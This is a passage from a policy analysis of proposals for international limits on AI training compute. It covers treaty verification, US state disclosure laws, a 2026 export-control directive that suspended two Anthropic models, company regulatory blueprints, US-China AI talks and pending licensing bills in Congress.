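A second source of information, such as cloud companies, would help. The board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies check for that notice before providing the chips. A developer would then need the cloud company's help to cheat. The check is much less useful when the developer owns its data centers, as Google does, or when a government orders both companies to keep quiet. Employees might still report a violation, and the board includes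 whistleblower protection among its four approaches to verification, but exposing a secret government project would take unusual courage.

Technical methods might eventually reduce the need for trust. Developers could keep encrypted records that are difficult to falsify, and inspectors could fit data centers with tamper-detecting power meters or devices that monitor traffic between chips. Future chips might confirm facts about a training run without revealing the model. Some experts expect hardware of this kind that works between rival states to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others consider it impossible.

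### Chips, inspectors and shared interests

Supporters of a treaty reply that withholding chips would be a better penalty than any FATF has. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. A bank may ignore the gray list, but a country that cannot buy chips cannot build a new frontier data center. This penalty should work well against countries such as Saudi Arabia or France. It works less well against China the more of its own chips China can make, and it hardly works against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and whose government leads the export controls.

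Enforcement also depends on countries being willing to cut off trade with a customer. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes two forms of enforcement. In the basic form, each member chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong form, which the Norvania example uses, every member's law already contains the restrictions. The strong form should prevent quiet exceptions for small countries. It is less convincing for the largest countries, because many members would have the same reason to change their laws at once.

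Outside inspectors could make up for a weak or compliant national regulator. MIRI's agreement goes furthest, sending an American and a Chinese inspector to the same data center. Their opposite loyalties would make it difficult for either government to hide a run at a declared site. Secret sites would remain a problem, and governments would be reluctant to let a rival near their most valuable computers. The board notes that even basic facts such as a data center's location or capacity can reveal strategic information. For the most sensitive work, it suggests neutral data centers that rival countries would build and guard together.

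The third reply is that the United States and China may both want the limit for their own sake. If a government believes that nobody could control a superintelligence, it has reason to fear one no matter who builds it. In the earlier example, a great power valued the model at $500 billion and stood to lose $300 billion if other countries found out. Even if detection were certain, breaking the limit would still gain it $200 billion, but complying would be the better choice if it saw more than a 1 percent chance that the model would do $20 trillion of damage at home. A regulator in such a country would be enforcing its own government's policy, and inspectors would mainly have to reassure each country that the other was complying.

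This seems the most promising reply for great powers, since neither trade penalties nor inspections can easily force them to comply. But whether it works depends on what their leaders believe. A leader who thinks the danger is remote, or that their own scientists could control the model, will see it as a valuable weapon that a rival may be about to build.

### Evidence that would settle the question

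A trial exchange of information would be an easy first step. The United States and China could declare their advanced chips to each other and compare the totals with manufacturers' sales records. If China's declaration was an unexplained 50,000 chips short, the United States would have good reason to doubt later reports. An accurate declaration would be weaker evidence that later reports could be trusted, since a government might be honest only because it had little to gain from lying before a limit was in force.

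Governments could also test the inspectors. A member country could agree with the treaty organization to hide a training run from the national regulator and the inspection teams, and see how long they took to find it. Repeated exercises would give a rough estimate of q, the chance of detection, which is now mostly guesswork.

It would be strong evidence that national regulators would enforce an international limit if a government stopped its own leading developer from training a model that its military wanted, without any foreign threat of punishment. No government has done this under a compute cap, because no country has adopted one.

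FATF's follow-up with the United States may provide some indirect evidence sooner. If the United States restored ownership reporting for domestic companies in response to its low rating, that would suggest criticism from other governments can influence even the most powerful member. If it kept the exemption without consequences, supporters of certification would have to explain why the United States would behave differently when the rule concerned its most advanced AI.

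## Whether national licensing comes first

Most plans for an international limit on AI had one leading country go first. Miotti wanted that country to cap training within its borders and draft a treaty that most other AI powers would sign by November 2024. Gladstone AI's plan began with an American licensing agency, and Aguirre's with an American pause. Trager and colleagues expected leading countries to build licensing systems that an international body could then certify.

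The United States was the obvious candidate for national licensing, since most frontier developers have their headquarters there. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no licensing law. Several states had passed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety plans, and the Trump administration had used export rules and private requests to hold back two companies' models.

### Disclosure laws in the states

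California's S.B. 1047, the toughest state bill, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but not to obtain a license. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes this "kill switch."

Newsom signed a lighter law, S.B. 53, in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as Biden's rescinded order. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) compares their requirements.

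The developer with the 10,000 chips would fall under the RAISE Act as Hochul signed it, because its training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP and costs more than $100 million. Before release, it would have to publish a safety protocol describing its tests, its cybersecurity and its precautions against "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It would have to send the protocol to state agencies but would not need their approval. If someone stole the model's weights, the developer would have 72 hours to report the theft. California allows 15 days to report what it defines as critical incidents, or 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

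New York's law, as signed, also includes a provision meant to close the distillation gap. It covers a smaller model trained with the help of a frontier model if the computing costs more than $5 million. At the chip price used earlier, $5 million buys about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4% of the main threshold. The small model in the earlier distillation example would cost about $250 to train this way, so it would stay exempt.

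One clause of the RAISE Act came closer to a license by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have assessed that risk themselves, and the state attorney general could have sued those who judged it badly. Hochul agreed with legislators to remove the clause before she signed the act. Both states also considered requiring developers to hire outside evaluators but dropped the idea, while Illinois kept it in S.B. 315.

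The state laws could be an early stage of the progression from notice to approval that Belfield expected, but so far the bills have become milder as they moved toward a governor's signature. The states have shown that disclosure requirements can pass, which makes them a more likely starting point for an international agreement than permit requirements.

### The June order and the export controls

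The federal government began to control releases after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to CSIS, and the White House briefly considered reviewing such models before release. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe".

The White House postponed a draft AI executive order in late May, and Trump signed a nearly identical one on June 2 (Lennett (2026), *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Under the order, the government asks developers to voluntarily share certain models with it up to 30 days before giving other partners access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a benchmark that may be classified (Fortune (2026)). The order states that it does not authorize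 "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, Anthropic received a directive barring every foreign national from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

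The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer could release a new model if regulators recalled every model with a weakness like this.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune 2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers, at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable, on June 30, after the company agreed to take steps against misuse of Fable's hacking abilities (Nextgov, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). OpenAI received clearance for a broad release on July 8.

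The administration finished its review framework in August but kept it private. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes this as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

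### Licensing without a licensing law

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. Participation is formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank worries most that a president could abuse this power, for example by secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or by holding back one company's model while letting a favored competitor release its own.

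Some conservatives agree. A post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June order really established an involuntary approval system, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The administration responds that developers take part voluntarily, citing the order's disclaimer. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) summarizes the official aim as balancing American leadership in AI with cybersecurity concerns. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks of controls making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

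The charge fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic needed a license to give any foreigner access to its models. Lutnick wrote in his letter ending the controls that a license was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI was under no known order, so it could probably have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without breaking the law, but it would have risked a directive like the one Anthropic received.

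Even in Anthropic's case, this system was much cruder than the ones legislators had proposed. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, an applicant would have known which permits it needed, received a decision within 60 days and been able to appeal. Anthropic received a letter without detailed reasons when, by its own account, hundreds of millions of people were already using its model. Training compute played no visible part in the decision.

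The government's legal authority most likely came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a license for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent these letters to firms selling chip equipment to China, but applying one to all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented.

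Legal researchers had partly foreseen this. While Biden's order was in force, LawAI examined whether the government could track and license frontier AI under existing laws, and concluded that a full system would need new legislation. But it considered export controls one of the most promising partial substitutes and thought new uses of them were likely in the near future. It also suggested that voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act could support a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime", a phrase that fairly describes what OpenAI experienced two years later.

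The same analysis shows how little export law covers. The law restricts transfers to foreigners, so a developer that served only verified Americans could in principle have continued operating. It also generally exempts software that anyone may freely download, so a company could escape the controls by publishing its weights, the one kind of release that officials can never reverse. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, by contrast, open models were the least likely to get a permit.

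### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Both companies had published plans for a federal law shortly before the controls began. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through OpenAI's June 2 blueprint provision by provision. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws nationwide and to override the states' own versions. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate every frontier model before release.

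CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. If two companies submitted models in the same week and CAISI had staff to evaluate only one, the other could be released without a finished evaluation. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. There is also no accepted way yet to measure two of the main risks on OpenAI's list, loss of control and AI that improves itself. If Congress overrode the state laws before such methods existed, developers would be subject to neither those laws nor a working federal system.

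OpenAI has also changed its view of the order in which rules should develop. Its 2023 post on superintelligence started with a future international agency and worked backward. The 2026 blueprint starts with the states and builds up to the federal government, and it calls the United States "particularly well positioned to help shape global governance". It leaves international coordination for governments to consider once they know more about the risks.

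Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's, with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Two days later the government stopped two of Anthropic's models with no such system in place. In a statement that evening, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

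Anthropic's plan would be more useful to an international body than OpenAI's. It would create an American regulator with the power to block releases. The international body could audit that regulator, much as ICAO audits national aviation authorities, and other countries could copy it. OpenAI's evaluator would produce test results that other governments might find useful, but it would have no power to block releases, so an auditor could not certify that it keeps dangerous models off the market. CSIS notes that Anthropic had earlier offered its transparency framework for use at the "federal, state, or international level", so the company evidently thinks one set of rules can serve at several levels.

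Neither approach leads naturally to a compute cap. Both concern release, and a cap has to stop a developer before it trains the model.

### Whether informal licensing helps a treaty

The June controls did show that a government can act fast. On the day it received the directive, Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing both of its models. Miotti's draft treaty would require every member to be able to cut off public access to a dangerous model. Few treaty supporters could have expected the United States to demonstrate this ability so soon, or against one of its own leading companies.

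The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the government benchmark planned under the June order could support a future mandatory system, because it could measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. That would help officials set the kind of capability threshold that Altman preferred in 2023.

A secret benchmark is of little use to other countries. If the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed sent assessors to certify the American system, they would ask which models need review, what standard those models must meet and how often the government has refused one. The first two answers are in an unpublished framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework allows companies to share their models with foreign governments. If it does not, British or French testers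 could not check the American results.

Using export law causes a further difficulty. A safety rule would restrict a dangerous model regardless of who used it, but the June directive restricted access by nationality and shut out citizens of allied countries. Foreign governments could reasonably read this as a warning against relying on American AI. Under a treaty, those same governments would have to trust American inspectors and perhaps give up some of their own chips.

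Other countries also could not count on the controls lasting, since the Commerce Department imposed them by letter and removed them by letter 18 days later. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) argued that such restrictions slow American companies and help Chinese ones win customers abroad. Supporters of the national-first plans expected this kind of pressure and hoped it would push the first country to seek a treaty that held its rivals to the same limits. In June the administration instead lifted the limits, which was easier.

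On balance, the episode probably set back jurisdictional certification, which depends on published standards and regulators that other countries can examine. It did less harm to the case for a cap. Its supporters can point out that the government acted only after a model judged too risky for foreigners had reached the public, and they see this weakness in any control that begins at release.

### Talks with China

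The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, took their first step toward joint action on AI without an American licensing law in place. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American side refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese side simply refers to AI. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating.

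On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

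Incident alerts are roughly the lowest step in the sequence that Scher and colleagues describe, and notices of major training runs come next. Giving these notices is a much bigger step than alerting another government to something that has already gone wrong, because a country must reveal what it is about to build. The notices are also useful only if the other side can check them.

Incident reporting is now the only measure from the national proposals that operates, or soon will, at nearly every level. California, New York and the EU all require it of companies, and the United States and China have agreed to a version between their governments. There is no sign that the state laws inspired this bilateral channel, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* likens to a nuclear hotline. Incident reporting may have spread simply because a government loses much less by reporting an accident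 than by giving up a model.

China's rules are another test of the idea that national licensing comes first. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. In practice this works much like a license for release, although officials have been concerned largely with political content. More than three years later, it has not led to an international licensing agreement, and neither have the EU's binding rules. Britain has instead sought common principles before passing its own law.

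National licensing, the first step in the sequence, has failed on the proposed timetable, at least in the United States. The second step, extending it internationally, has been only partly tried. No government has moved from a domestic compute cap toward a shared one, because none has a domestic cap. Countries that do control releases have kept those controls for their own purposes.

### Bills before Congress and plans for 2027

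Congress could still enact national licensing as a first step toward international caps, but even the senators who called for a licensing body in 2023 have since asked for less. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require an official to approve the test results before release.

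The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, relies on disclosure and audits. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that developers would publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and that licensed private auditors would check their work. The draft would also stop states from regulating frontier development for three years. The Center for American Progress describes two later bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to set rules for federal intervention. It does not say that either bill would require approval before release.

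Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were discussing a stronger power in September. Their bill would let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. This power resembles the veto in the 2024 bill by Romney and colleagues, and would give a proper legal basis to what happened to Anthropic.

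Only the Ban Superintelligence Act clearly returns to licensing. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would issue permits for work on advanced AI and have full access to developers' data centers. The department could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology develops, and the worst offenders could spend 20 years in prison. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support the act, but it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will.

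| Proposal | Before release | Can the government say no? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Developer must join a federal testing program | No explicit power to refuse approval |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Developer publishes its safety framework; private auditors review it | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI evaluates the model | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer's model undergoes aviation-style testing | Yes, before or after release |
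| Senate negotiations, 2026 | Developer designs the model to prevent catastrophic risks | Yes, subject to court challenge |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Developer needs a permit to work on advanced AI | Yes, before development |

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, lists their plans. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the Great American AI Act draft, wants independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards and wants clearer rules on when companies are liable for harm. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI. Committee chairs will also be able to make company executives testify.

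President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, still thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, or a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

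The details of such a law would matter more for a treaty than the date it passed. Trahan's independent evaluations would give other countries test results to compare with their own. A power to block releases, with published standards and court review, would give an international body something to certify. Only a permit required before training would create the kind of regulator that could enforce a compute cap, and the bill that includes one, the Ban Superintelligence Act, is the least likely to pass.
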